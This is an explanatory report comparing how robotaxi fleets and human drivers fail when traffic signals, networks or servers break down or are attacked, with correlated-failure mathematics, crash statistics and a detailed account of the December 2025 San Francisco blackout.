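# How automated vehicles and human drivers fail differently when road infrastructure is attacked or breaks down

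## What an automated vehicle needs from the road, the network and its operator

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver, within set conditions. A robotaxi is a driverless vehicle that carries paying passengers as part of a company's fleet. Companies run robotaxi fleets in American and Chinese cities and in the Gulf, and have begun trials in Europe. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at 4,000 vehicles in October 2026.

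Vehicles in a fleet share software, maps, servers and a pool of remote staff. A fault in any of these, or an attack on one, can stop or mislead many vehicles at once. Human drivers share roads and traffic lights, but each judges the scene alone, so their errors are more scattered and they often find a way round unforeseen problems. They can also fail together, as in evacuation traffic jams. The following example of a single vehicle at an ordinary junction shows where a disturbance can enter a fleet.

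### One robotaxi at a junction

A Waymo car is approaching traffic lights, where it will turn left. Its software already has a detailed map of the junction, including the lanes, the stop line and the position of each light. Its sensors detect what is there now.

Cameras capture colour and text, such as the colour of a traffic light, the wording of a sign and the brake lights of the vehicle in front. Lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections to measure the distance and shape of objects, even at night, but it cannot tell a red light from a green one. Radar works in a similar way with radio waves. It produces a coarser picture but measures speed directly and copes better with bad weather. Waymo (2026) claims that its imaging radar works in a range of severe conditions and so gives the software more time to make out an object. External microphones pick up sirens. The software then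 combines the data from all these sensors into one picture, a step called sensor fusion.

Waymo (2024) lists 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views all round the vehicle out to 500 metres. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* reports that the previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars, and that the new system now runs on public roads without safety drivers. Overlap protects a single car because, if mud blocks one camera, another sensor still covers that patch of road. It protects a fleet less, because every car with the same sensors and software has the same weak points.

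The car also has to know its position to within much less than a lane's width. Satellite positioning, such as GPS, gives a first estimate, but tall buildings can throw it off by several metres. Wheel and motion sensors update the estimate between satellite fixes. The software then compares the kerbs, poles and walls around the car with those on the map and adjusts the estimate until the two agree. According to Automotive Dive, Waymo pinpoints its cars' locations this way, by matching custom maps with live sensor data. A human driver doesn't need to know her coordinates, because she can see the lane and stay in it.

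An automated vehicle's software plans on two scales. It plans a route as a list of streets, which it can change if a road closes. It also plans the next few seconds of driving by predicting where others, such as a cyclist or an oncoming van, may go, comparing possible paths for the car and picking one. It repeats this many times a second. Companies build their systems differently, so a weakness in one may not exist in another. Tesla's robotaxis, for example, have cameras but no lidar, and The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* describes Tesla's software as an "end-to-end neural network", a single model that learned from video of human driving.

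### Advice from a distance

A stalled lorry may block the turning lane, or a worker may wave traffic through a red light. Waymo (2024) claims that its software handles the "vast majority" of such situations unaided. Otherwise the car sends a request to remote assistance, which Waymo then called fleet response. Human staff respond to these requests over a network, usually without steering the vehicle. An agent looks at the camera views and replies, perhaps that the lane is closed and the next one is open. The software checks the reply against its sensor data and may reject it. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares the agent's job to air traffic control.

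In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes the car over the network. The link has to be continuous and fast, because a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres during a one-second delay. Delay matters less for remote advice, since the car just waits longer if an adviser answers ten seconds late. According to Changing Lanes, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox works much as Waymo does, while the Chinese operators Apollo Go (owned by Baidu) and WeRide use remote driving.

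Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) maintains that the company's remote assistants advise its vehicles rather than control them. The safety engineer Philip Koopman disputes that distinction in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that the assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators, and that this raises questions about their qualifications. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that some of them work in the Philippines, 8,500 miles away.

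For fleet failures, the label matters less than how much the cars depend on people to answer their requests. If a car stands still until someone answers, the traffic behind it waits longer when fewer people are free. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to a company letter quoted by Futurism. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, which is plenty when requests are spread out but was too few when the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 triggered many at once.

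### What the vehicle takes from outside

At the junction, the car has so far relied on many outside supports. The table lists each one beside what a human driver would use.

| Outside support | What a robotaxi takes from it | What a human driver uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Right of way, which cameras read from the colour of the light | The same lights; if they fail, eye contact, gestures and taking turns |
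| Signs and lane markings | Speed limits, priorities and lane edges, alongside the stored map | The same signs, plus memory of the street and the line of cars ahead |
| Mobile network | The link to remote assistance and to the company | Nothing, for the driving itself; a phone for directions |
| Satellite positioning | A first estimate of position | Landmarks, street names, a question to a passer-by |
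| Company servers | Trip orders, new maps and software, the queue of help requests | The passenger's spoken address and the driver's own judgement |
| Electricity | Charging at the depot, and power for the signals and phone masts | A fuel tank or another charger; the same powered signals |
| Recovery crews | People who come to drive or tow a stuck car away | The driver steers or pushes the car aside, or calls a tow truck |

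Human drivers depend on some of these things too. They need the lights, and a taxi driver who follows an app all day may know the streets less well than the table assumes. But most of a human driver's fallbacks are in the car, whereas a robotaxi reaches most of its fallbacks over a radio link.

These supports also depend on one another. A power cut can turn off traffic signals and leave phone masts running on batteries, so a car may reach a junction without working signals just as its link to human help weakens. After the San Francisco blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars could have received no assistance if all wireless communication had gone down. He said he had not asked Waymo whether its cars can switch between several mobile networks.

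Recovery crews are easy to overlook because they have little to do on a normal day. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* notes that a bigger fleet needs more remote staff and more depot workers to charge and maintain the cars. Vehicle design also affects how easily a stopped car can be moved. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a police officer who finds one blocking a junction cannot get in and drive it to the kerb.

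### When is a stopped car safely stopped?

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, meaning the places and conditions for which its engineers designed it. A domain might cover certain streets in daylight and darkness, and in rain, but not on ice. A change in conditions can put a car outside its domain even if the car hasn't moved. For example, a power cut does this if the domain requires working traffic lights.

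An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. On a quiet street, it could stop in a parking space. In the middle of a junction, the answer is less obvious, and experts disagree about how good a stop has to be to count as a minimal risk condition.

The disagreement depends on the level of automation. SAE J3016, a standard from SAE International, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it requests this. At level 4 the system must handle its own failures within its domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in, and reach a minimal risk condition even if no person helps. Level 5 removes the limits of the domain. Robotaxis count as level 4, which is the usual justification for operating them with no one in the driver's seat.

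Smith tests that classification by looking at what a car does while it waits for remote assistance. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, level 4 is the right label. If it just pauses in a live lane, "in a way that a human driver would not", level 3 is arguably better, because a person has to resolve the situation. He first made this argument conditionally because he did not know what Waymo's software does during the wait. After the blackout, in which Waymo cars appeared to stop in junctions and travel lanes, he wrote that the jams showed why he had spent four years asking for a "floor" under the definition, a minimum standard that a stop must meet.

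In its description of fleet response, Waymo says that the software goes on using new information while it waits, and that a change in the scene may clear the problem, but not where the car is standing. Changing Lanes writes that the system can refuse unsuitable guidance and remain in its "safe state". It is unclear whether that state is safe for everyone affected. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can still hold up an ambulance, the bus behind it, or forty other robotaxis.

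Smith's comparison with a human driver seems to imply that the floor should apply to hesitation and not to mechanical breakdown. A car with failed brakes or blinded sensors may have nowhere better to stop than where it is, and a strict rule that it must reach the kerb could make it drive when it should not. People whose engines die stop in the lane too, and nobody considers them worse drivers for it. Smith objects to a working car that halts because its software cannot resolve what to do next, in a place where a person would have edged forward. This reading seems right for a single car, and the case for it seems stronger for a fleet, where many cars may hesitate over the same thing. If such a stop counts as a minimal risk condition, a company can have a hundred cars standing in traffic that all formally meet the requirement.

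### Breakdown, disabling and deception

A car's outside supports can fail in three ways. Accidental breakdown includes power cuts, server faults and faded lane markings. In deliberate disabling, someone takes a support away, for example by blocking a radio signal or damaging a roadside cabinet. In deliberate deception, the support appears to work, but someone has falsified the information it provides, such as a sign altered so that the software misreads it, a wrong position or an instruction that did not come from the company.

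An automated vehicle's software can usually detect that a signal is gone, but it may not be able to tell whether the signal broke down or was deliberately disabled. Unlike an accidental failure, an attack can be timed for a busy hour and repeated once the repair crew has left. How often a network fails by chance is therefore a poor guide to how often it would fail under attack. A backup that copes with accidental failures may also be useless if the attacker can reach it by the same route as the main system.

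Deception is harder to notice than a lost signal, because nothing is missing. A car that loses its position can slow down and stop, but one with a false position may keep driving as normal. A backup helps only if the software compares it with the main source and can tell which is wrong. The two kinds of failure overlap, since a false obstacle can stop a car just as a lost signal can, and a mapping error can mislead a car without an attacker. The large fleet stoppages that are publicly known were accidents, whereas most of what researchers know about deception comes from demonstrations and simulations. No mass terrorist attack on a robotaxi fleet is publicly known.

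### How many vehicles share one system

Any of these disturbances spreads further when more vehicles rely on the same thing. For a power cut, the number in one city matters more than the world total. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates for Waymo in September 2026: over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, with smaller fleets elsewhere. The city figures total somewhat more than 3,600, which fits DiMauro's 4,000 a few weeks later. She also reports a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. KSL's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* attributes the plan to people familiar with the matter, so it is much less certain than the current count.

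Tesla's total is less certain. Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026) found 1,302 Tesla robotaxis in the Texas state register on 11 November, against 1,297 for Waymo. The site warns that registered cars are not necessarily in service, and the gap can be large. Bloomberg's September estimates for Waymo's Texan cities total only about 500, though two months of growth may explain some of the difference. Tesla Mag counted 874 Jaguars among the Waymo vehicles and 423 from the Chinese group Geely. A fault in one model could leave the other unaffected, but a failure of the company's servers would affect both.

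In China, Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The Straits Times describes Apollo Go as the country's largest operator. In *百度Q3财报*, 杨 (2026) gives no vehicle count for Apollo Go, but reports that it had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter.

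WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 2,300 robotaxis on 31 October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. Abroad, WeRide supplies driving technology and remote support, while local partners pay for the cars and handle most other operations. Two fleets with different owners and brands can therefore depend on the same software and remote staff.

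## Why fleet failures arrive together and human failures mostly do not

When vehicles have so much in common, a thousand of them may, for some purposes, carry a single shared risk rather than a thousand separate ones. Reliability engineers developed the vocabulary and some fairly simple mathematics for this problem long before robotaxis, largely for nuclear power stations, where a spare pump is no help if the same flood disables both it and the main pump.

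### Independent, correlated and common-cause failure

Two failures are independent if one does not change the chance of the other. For example, a puncture in Phoenix and a puncture in Atlanta are independent. Suppose each of two cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million.

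Two failures are correlated when they occur together more often than the product of their separate probabilities predicts. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 when two cars always fail together. The most obvious source of correlation is a common-cause failure, in which several units fail because of one shared cause, such as a server fault or a power cut. One failure can also lead to another, as when a stalled car blocks the car behind it. Shared conditions can correlate failures too. Rain, for example, raises the chance of a skid for everyone on the road without determining who will skid.

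The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a common-cause group as a set of components with a "high potential for failure due to the same cause", usually because they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. A robotaxi fleet fits almost all of that description because its vehicles share software, maps and depots. Human drivers in a city share the weather and often a navigation app, but they learned to drive from different teachers, and nobody can change how they all drive overnight.

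### The variance of a fleet

Take N vehicles, each with probability p of failing in a given hour, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The average number of failures is Np, whatever the value of r. The variance, which measures how far the count strays from that average, does depend on r:

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The first part, Np(1 − p), is the variance in the number of failed cars when cars fail independently, with each of the N cars contributing p(1 − p). When p is small, this part is almost equal to the average number of failures, Np. The square bracket adjusts for correlation. Each car has N − 1 others that might fail along with it, and each of those pairings adds a fraction r of a single car's variance. The bracket equals 1 when r is 0 and rises to N when r is 1, at which point either every car fails or none does. For simplicity, the formula assumes that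 every car has the same p and every pair of cars the same r.

Because the bracket multiplies r by N − 1, a correlation too small to notice between two cars can account for most of the variance in the number of failures across a large fleet. If r is 0.001, that variance is about twice what it would be with independent failures for a fleet of 1,000 cars, and about five times for 4,000 cars, roughly the size of Waymo's fleet in October 2026.

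Insurers rely on claims being largely independent. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures the typical swing in the number of claims or failures. If claims are independent, it grows only with the square root of the number of policies, so a large insurer's losses are proportionally steadier than a small one's. If car failures have any fixed correlation above zero, the standard deviation for a large fleet grows in proportion to the fleet's size, and adding cars no longer makes the number of failures proportionally steadier.

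### An invented fleet of 1,000 cars

If 1,000 cars each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any hour, and they fail independently, one car fails per hour on average. No cars fail in a little over a third of hours. Ten or more would fail in the same hour about once in a thousand years of continuous running, so a small recovery team could cope.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each car's risk comes from one shared cause, such as the failure of a server that every car needs. The cars' own faults then account for 0.9 failures an hour across the fleet. The shared cause has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any hour and stops all 1,000 cars when it does, which adds an average of 0.1 failures an hour and keeps the total at one. But about once every 14 months (10,000 hours), the whole fleet stops at once, and a recovery team used to collecting one car an hour has 1,000 to collect.

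Engineers call this the beta-factor model. Beta is the share of a component's failure rate that comes from shared causes, here 0.1, and the model treats the remaining failures as independent. When failures are rare, beta and r are nearly equal, because the chance that two particular cars fail in the same hour is then about the chance of the shared cause, beta times p. Dividing this by a single car's variance gives roughly beta.

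Setting r to 0.1 in the formula raises the variance from about 1 to about 101, and the standard deviation from 1 to 10. Yet an hour with about ten failures would practically never occur. The standard deviation is 10 because it combines thousands of ordinary hours with one disastrous hour. The high variance is therefore a sign that the fleet has a problem, but it can't be used to predict how many cars will stop.

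The model is crude because, in its simplest form, a shared cause disables every unit or none. Real disturbances are usually partial, since some cars are parked and others are in another city. Nuclear analysts also use more detailed models, with separate shares for events that disable two units, three units and so on. Estimating beta is a harder problem. Pumps and valves have decades of failure records, but a new software release can introduce a shared fault that appears in no earlier record. The figure of 14 months also depends on the shared cause occurring at random, whereas an attacker would choose when to strike.

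### What average crash rates leave out

Over 10,000 hours, both versions of the invented fleet have about 10,000 failures, so their failure rates per hour and per mile are about the same. The failures are scattered over time in the independent version, but in the version with the shared server, 1,000 of them happen in a single hour and the other 9,000 or so are scattered.

The weaker fleet may even look better on average for a time. The fleet with the shared server has roughly a 40% chance of getting through a whole year without a server failure, and in such a year its record would be about 10% better than the independent fleet's.

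Published comparisons of robotaxis and human drivers are averages of this kind. The latest, from Waymo, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 82% fewer with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. The reductions were similar in an earlier Waymo update, at about 170 million miles (92%, 82% and 83%).

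These differences are large. Waymo publishes the underlying data and did the analysis itself, although peer-reviewed journals have published the method in papers that covered fewer miles. The human benchmark excludes motorways and includes every driver in the area, drunk or sober, because nobody has usable mileage figures for sober drivers alone. Waymo's analysis does not adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that increase, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be closer to 75%.

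The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo counts 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark predicts, which implies about 58 expected and three actual. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, but with only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%.

Waymo uses the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of events that happen independently, to calculate the comparison's margins of error. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a clipped cyclist in Phoenix and a rear-end collision in Austin. But if a faulty software release caused thirty crashes in one afternoon, those crashes would not be independent, and the real uncertainty would be wider than the published margins.

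The comparison also includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If a robotaxi stops across a junction and two other drivers collide while trying to get round it, the comparison doesn't count that crash, nor does it count a delay to an ambulance. This can leave out a lot. San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of the five areas, at 90%, even though the period includes the blackout of December 2025, when many Waymo cars stopped at once.

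Waymo's low crash rate is therefore good evidence about how its cars handle ordinary traffic, but very weak evidence about whether they will stop at the same time. To estimate r, a regulator needs the time and place of every stoppage.

### What people do at a dead traffic light

A dark signal, meaning a traffic light that has lost power, is a useful test of human drivers because a blackout takes the same support away from all of them. In *Power Failures can Affect Highway Systems*, the State of Oregon tells drivers to treat the junction as an all-way stop, where whoever stops first goes first and anyone in doubt gives way.

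The rule doesn't resolve every case, so people also use glances, waves and short pauses. Traffic Control Corp's *If a Traffic Signal Is Out of Order*, a vendor's guide, advises drivers to make eye contact or pause briefly to check that others are yielding. It also claims that drivers often misunderstand the duty to give way when turning left. Communications of the ACM points out that automated cars must continually coordinate with people in other cars and on the street, so they need substitutes for these gestures.

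Some drivers don't stop at all when traffic lights are out. In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Traffic lights out?*, a St Paul resident describes people driving straight through dead lights after a storm. A columnist in the Bainbridge Island Review's *If light's out, it's 4-way stop* (2024) suspects the cause is ignorance and surprise rather than selfishness. On this account, a driver who doesn't know what to do does nothing, so the car continues into the junction.

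When unsure at a dead traffic signal, a robotaxi tends to stay put, while a person may keep going. Waymo designs its cars to treat dead signals as four-way stops, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), but many of them stood still in the San Francisco blackout. So robotaxi failures at dead signals mostly block lanes, whereas human failures mostly cause crashes.

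Crash records fit the columnist's account. For *Guidelines for Traffic Signal Energy Back-Up Systems* (2009), Wallace, Wojtowicz and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 New York State police reports from 2003 to 2007 in which an officer had listed a non-working traffic control as a contributing factor. They identified 310 crashes at dark signals. About 78% were right-angle collisions, in which one driver crosses another's path, and 11% were rear-end collisions. Crashes with injuries were nearly twice as common as crashes without. Junctions with turning bays accounted for 47% of the dark-signal crashes but 29% of all crashes, which suggests that drivers find it harder to take turns entering a junction when its layout is more complicated.

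An average of 62 crashes a year is not many for a whole state, but it is almost certainly an undercount. Wallace and colleagues excluded every unclear report and had records from only one type of police form. They also had no count of drivers who crossed dark junctions safely, so they couldn't calculate the risk of a single crossing.

Zhang's *Traffic crashes, injuries at stoplights spiked in Houston area after Hurricane Beryl* uses state records for eight counties to compare crashes before and after the storm, which hit in July 2024. In the following week, crashes at junctions with traffic lights rose from about 62 a day to 104, and the number of people injured in them rose from 34 a day to 48, or roughly 100 extra people over the week. The acting police chief urged residents to stay off the roads, warning that drivers didn't know dark junctions were there until they were in the middle of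 them. If people drove less as a result, the risk per mile rose by more than the daily counts did. However, not every light was out, and storm damage may have caused some of the crashes.

In the days after an ice storm, Austin had three times as many crashes as the year before, according to the Austin Monitor's *Dark traffic signals lead to havoc, hazards across Austin* (2023). Ice must explain part of the increase, but ambulance crews reported more collisions than usual well after the roads had thawed.

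Human improvisation may not be safe, but it keeps traffic moving. In the Northeast blackout of August 2003, all 11,600 junctions with traffic lights in New York City lost their signals, according to *New York State Climate Impacts Assessment Chapter 09*. The subway also stopped, with 400,000 passengers in its tunnels. People took taxis or walked. The chapter has no crash figures for that day, so we don't know how safe it was to keep the taxis running. But the taxis didn't depend on the grid or on the phone networks, which also failed. When mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, police officers and volunteers directed traffic by hand at some junctions in Madrid.

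### When human drivers fail together

Human drivers can also fail in groups. Many of New York's 2006 crashes at traffic signals that had lost power followed a single October snowstorm around Buffalo, which left some areas without power for more than a week. When there is a wreck in dense fog, drivers who can't see far enough to stop run into it, and those behind them do the same. One such pile-up, on a Tennessee interstate in December 1990, involved 99 vehicles and killed 12 people.

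Evacuations produce jams even when every driver behaves sensibly, because the roads can't hold everyone at once. As Hurricane Rita approached in September 2005, well over two million people left the Houston area, and cars ran out of fuel in queues many miles long.

Human drivers come closest to failing like a fleet when they follow the same navigation app. In June 2019, Google Maps suggested a detour around a crash near Denver's airport, and about a hundred drivers followed it onto a dirt road that rain had turned to mud. They had received the same bad advice from one company's server and stopped judging the route for themselves. But drivers can still ignore an app, or turn back when they see cars stuck ahead.

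In most of these cases, the shared cause raises everyone's risk but does not determine what each driver will do. Suppose 1,000 human drivers have the same average risk as the invented fleet, but their risk triples in one hour out of every hundred, perhaps because of a storm. In a bad hour, about three drivers fail instead of one. The correlation between any two drivers' failures is only about 0.00004.

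| Invented case, 1,000 vehicles | Average failures an hour | Correlation (r) | Variance | What a bad hour looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | Ten or more fail, about once in 1,000 years |
| A tenth of the risk from one shared cause | 1 | 0.1 | 101 | All 1,000 fail, about once in 14 months |
| Everyone's risk triples in 1 hour out of 100 | 1 | 0.00004 | 1.04 | About three fail, about once in four days |

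A small r still matters across a whole city. With a million drivers instead of 1,000, the same correlation makes the variance about 39 times what it would be if failures were independent. A bad hour with nearly 3,000 failures instead of 1,000 would be noticeable in the city's hospitals. Even then, about 997 in 1,000 drivers would get through the hour without failing, and some of them could help clear the road.

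The comparison depends on the kind of disturbance. Fog and evacuations can stop a much larger share of human drivers than the table assumes, and a robotaxi company could keep its cars off the road in fog. The table seems to represent the difference fairly for failures of signals, servers and networks.

### Would anyone bother to attack?

A common objection to worrying about attacks is that roads are already easy to sabotage and hardly anyone does it. A well-known version is the xkcd webcomic *Self-Driving Issues* (2018). One character worries that someone could make self-driving cars crash by painting false lines on a road or dropping a cardboard pedestrian onto a highway. He then realises that the same tricks would work on human drivers, and asks what is stopping people now. The comic's answer is that most people aren't murderers. The hover text includes the joke that if this changed, "we'll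 need to push out a firmware update or something".

The fan-written explain xkcd commentary on the comic *Self-Driving Issues* explains that human and automated drivers rely on the same signs and markings, so anyone who tampers with them endangers both. It also notes that software can be fooled by things a person would see through at once. Even so, the comic makes the good point that road safety has always depended on strangers choosing not to cause harm, and a list of possible tricks is weak evidence of how often anyone will try them.

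The usual reply is that shared software changes the scale, cost and distance of an attack. A scoring method in *Assessment of System-Level Cyber Attack Vulnerability for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Comert, Chowdhury and Nicol, 2020) helps test this. It multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that the attack then does damage, and the expected size of its effects. The comic's argument concerns only the probability of an attack.

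The reply is right about scale. A compromised service could affect every car that relies on it, while false lines affect only the cars on one stretch of road. The San Francisco blackout, though accidental, showed that one cause can stop many robotaxis at once.

Evidence about deliberate attacks is more modest and comes mainly from models. Comert and colleagues simulated a platoon, a line of cars that exchange speed data by radio so they can follow one another closely. Slightly false speed data changed delays by about 50% on average, and grossly false data by more than 100%. In a simulated network of connected traffic signals, attacks lengthened average queues and delays by 3% to 17%, depending on the measure and on whether the network had backup sensors. The researchers took many of their inputs from earlier literature and measured delay rather than injuries. Attacks on traffic signals would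 also hold up human drivers, so only the platoon result bears directly on what vehicles share with one another.

Distance affects how likely an attack is. Someone who wants to paint false lines has to go to the road and risk being seen. An attack over a network can come from another country, so there are many more possible attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million wants to cause this kind of harm. A city of a million people would probably contain no such person, while five billion internet users would include about 500. Few of the 500 would have the skill, but some criminal groups and governments do, and we can't predict what they will do from the claim that most people aren't murderers.

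Someone who would never cause a crash might still stop a fleet for ransom, as a protest or as a joke. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by hand, one at a time. The comic's argument is therefore much stronger for attacks meant to kill than for attacks meant to disable.

Tampering with a road can take little more than cheap paint, while breaking into a well-defended company takes skill and patience. But when cars share software, nearly all of the attacker's effort comes before reaching the first car, and each further car takes almost none. If a company makes its fleet five times as large without improving its defences, an attacker can reach five times as many cars with about the same effort.

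The reply contains good reasons to expect more potential attackers and larger effects than the comic suggests. But there are no known cases of such an attack from which to estimate how likely one is.

No one can correct every human driver at once, and a city that teaches drivers to treat dark traffic signals as all-way stops will have to teach them again before the next blackout. A robotaxi company can correct a shared fault in every car within days by sending a software update, but an attacker who gained control of the update channel would have access to the whole fleet.

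## When traffic lights go dark and remote staff are overloaded

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and waited there for advice from remote staff. California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi companies to carry passengers, then asked the companies and the city what had happened. Waymo (2026) filed its answers on 30 January. The city replied two weeks later with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency also wrote on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments.

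Both sides had something to gain. Waymo argued that the blackout raised no issue for the commission's new rules, while the city wanted access to data that Waymo keeps confidential. Their accounts are mostly consistent but differ on when the trouble began.

### From noon to midnight

| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals. Its cars cross them without notable trouble for some hours. | Waymo |
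| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the burning substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic. | SFMTA |
| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own sites have lost power. | Waymo |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down. | Waymo |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car stops on the way. | SFMTA |
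| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of them. | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and starts parking or recalling its cars. | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of robotaxi incidents than at any other time that day. | SFMTA |

Neither filing explains why the requests surged at 5 pm, five hours after the first lights failed. It was the last Saturday before Christmas, so traffic may have been building, and the sun set a few minutes before five.

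Waymo's account of a quiet afternoon is also incomplete, because some cars were causing problems before the requests piled up. The car at the substation was in the way at 2:20 pm, and the city's emergency dispatchers were calling Waymo's hotline for first responders from about 3 pm.

Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), a reprint of a San Francisco Chronicle article, describes the evening through text messages between the mayor, Daniel Lurie, and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. Lurie wrote at 5:46 pm that a Waymo car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. He sent five messages in three hours, with locations across the city. At 8:24 pm Mawakana replied that all the locations were clear, and had been before 7 pm, and that her teams were still finding new ones.

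The suspension at 5:55 pm stopped new trips but did not clear cars already stopped in junctions. Cars returning to a depot also had to cross the same blacked-out streets, and one widely shared video showed Waymo cars jammed outside the depot at 14th and Folsom Streets. These delays probably explain why the city's reports peaked after the suspension, although people may also have reported some incidents late.

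### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the blackout area at some point. They had 1,593 stoppage events, or just under two per car on average. California defines a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help.

Some later accounts mistake the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, makes the same mistake in its summary of a hearing on 2 March. Waymo probably didn't have 1,500 cars in San Francisco at the time, since Bloomberg estimated that it had just over 1,200 there nine months later.

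Waymo says that not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some cars may have stopped because of heavy traffic, other people's erratic driving or a stationary vehicle in front. Waymo also says that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. These are fair points, but the vehicle in front may have been another stalled robotaxi, and the blackout caused much of the heavy traffic. Waymo gave no figure for an ordinary Saturday, so we can't work out how many of the 1,593 stops were above the usual number.

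More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. That doesn't tell us how long they lasted, because a car that blocked a junction for forty minutes and then drove away would count towards the 96%. We know only that each stop lasted at least two minutes, which adds up to at least 53 hours in total. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to say at the March hearing how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

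People had to retrieve the remaining cars. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders moved two more. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

Three days after the blackout, Waymo reported in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. Most crossings must have gone fairly smoothly, because even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four crossings. But Waymo doesn't say how many of the 7,000 crossings followed a long wait.

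The city's figures instead measure how often people noticed a problem and reported it. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one robotaxi. The true number was almost certainly higher, because SFMTA left out complaints that gave no location, and city staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping.

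### Fire crews, an ambulance and buses

The blackout would have stretched the emergency services even without robotaxis. Emergency operators took 3,978 calls, about 40% more than on an average day, and the large majority had nothing to do with automated vehicles. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with an average of 507. People were stuck in lifts, and the loss of power set off building alarms.

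The fire department's dispatch records show three cases where Waymo cars made its work harder. At the substation, firefighters had to move a car to make room for the crews behind them. Near 7th and Natoma Streets, a disabled car stopped an ambulance that had left at 5:14 pm. Staff called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55 pm to ask when help would come, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient.

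The first crew reached the Grant Avenue fire within four minutes, but a Waymo car fully blocked the street for another unit. The city had already sent robotaxi companies two messages telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 pm and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent a large majority of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline backed up and failed at the same time as the queue for remote staff. It had also failed during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

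Stalled Waymo cars also blocked Muni, the city's public transport service, in seven of the 42 incidents, and delayed one Muni vehicle by 41 minutes. Muni's controllers described more cases orally than they wrote down. One empty robotaxi can delay fifty people if it blocks a full bus.

### From a dark signal to a traffic jam

A Waymo car can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and take its turn without help. In some cases, especially in a blackout, it first sends remote assistance a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer.

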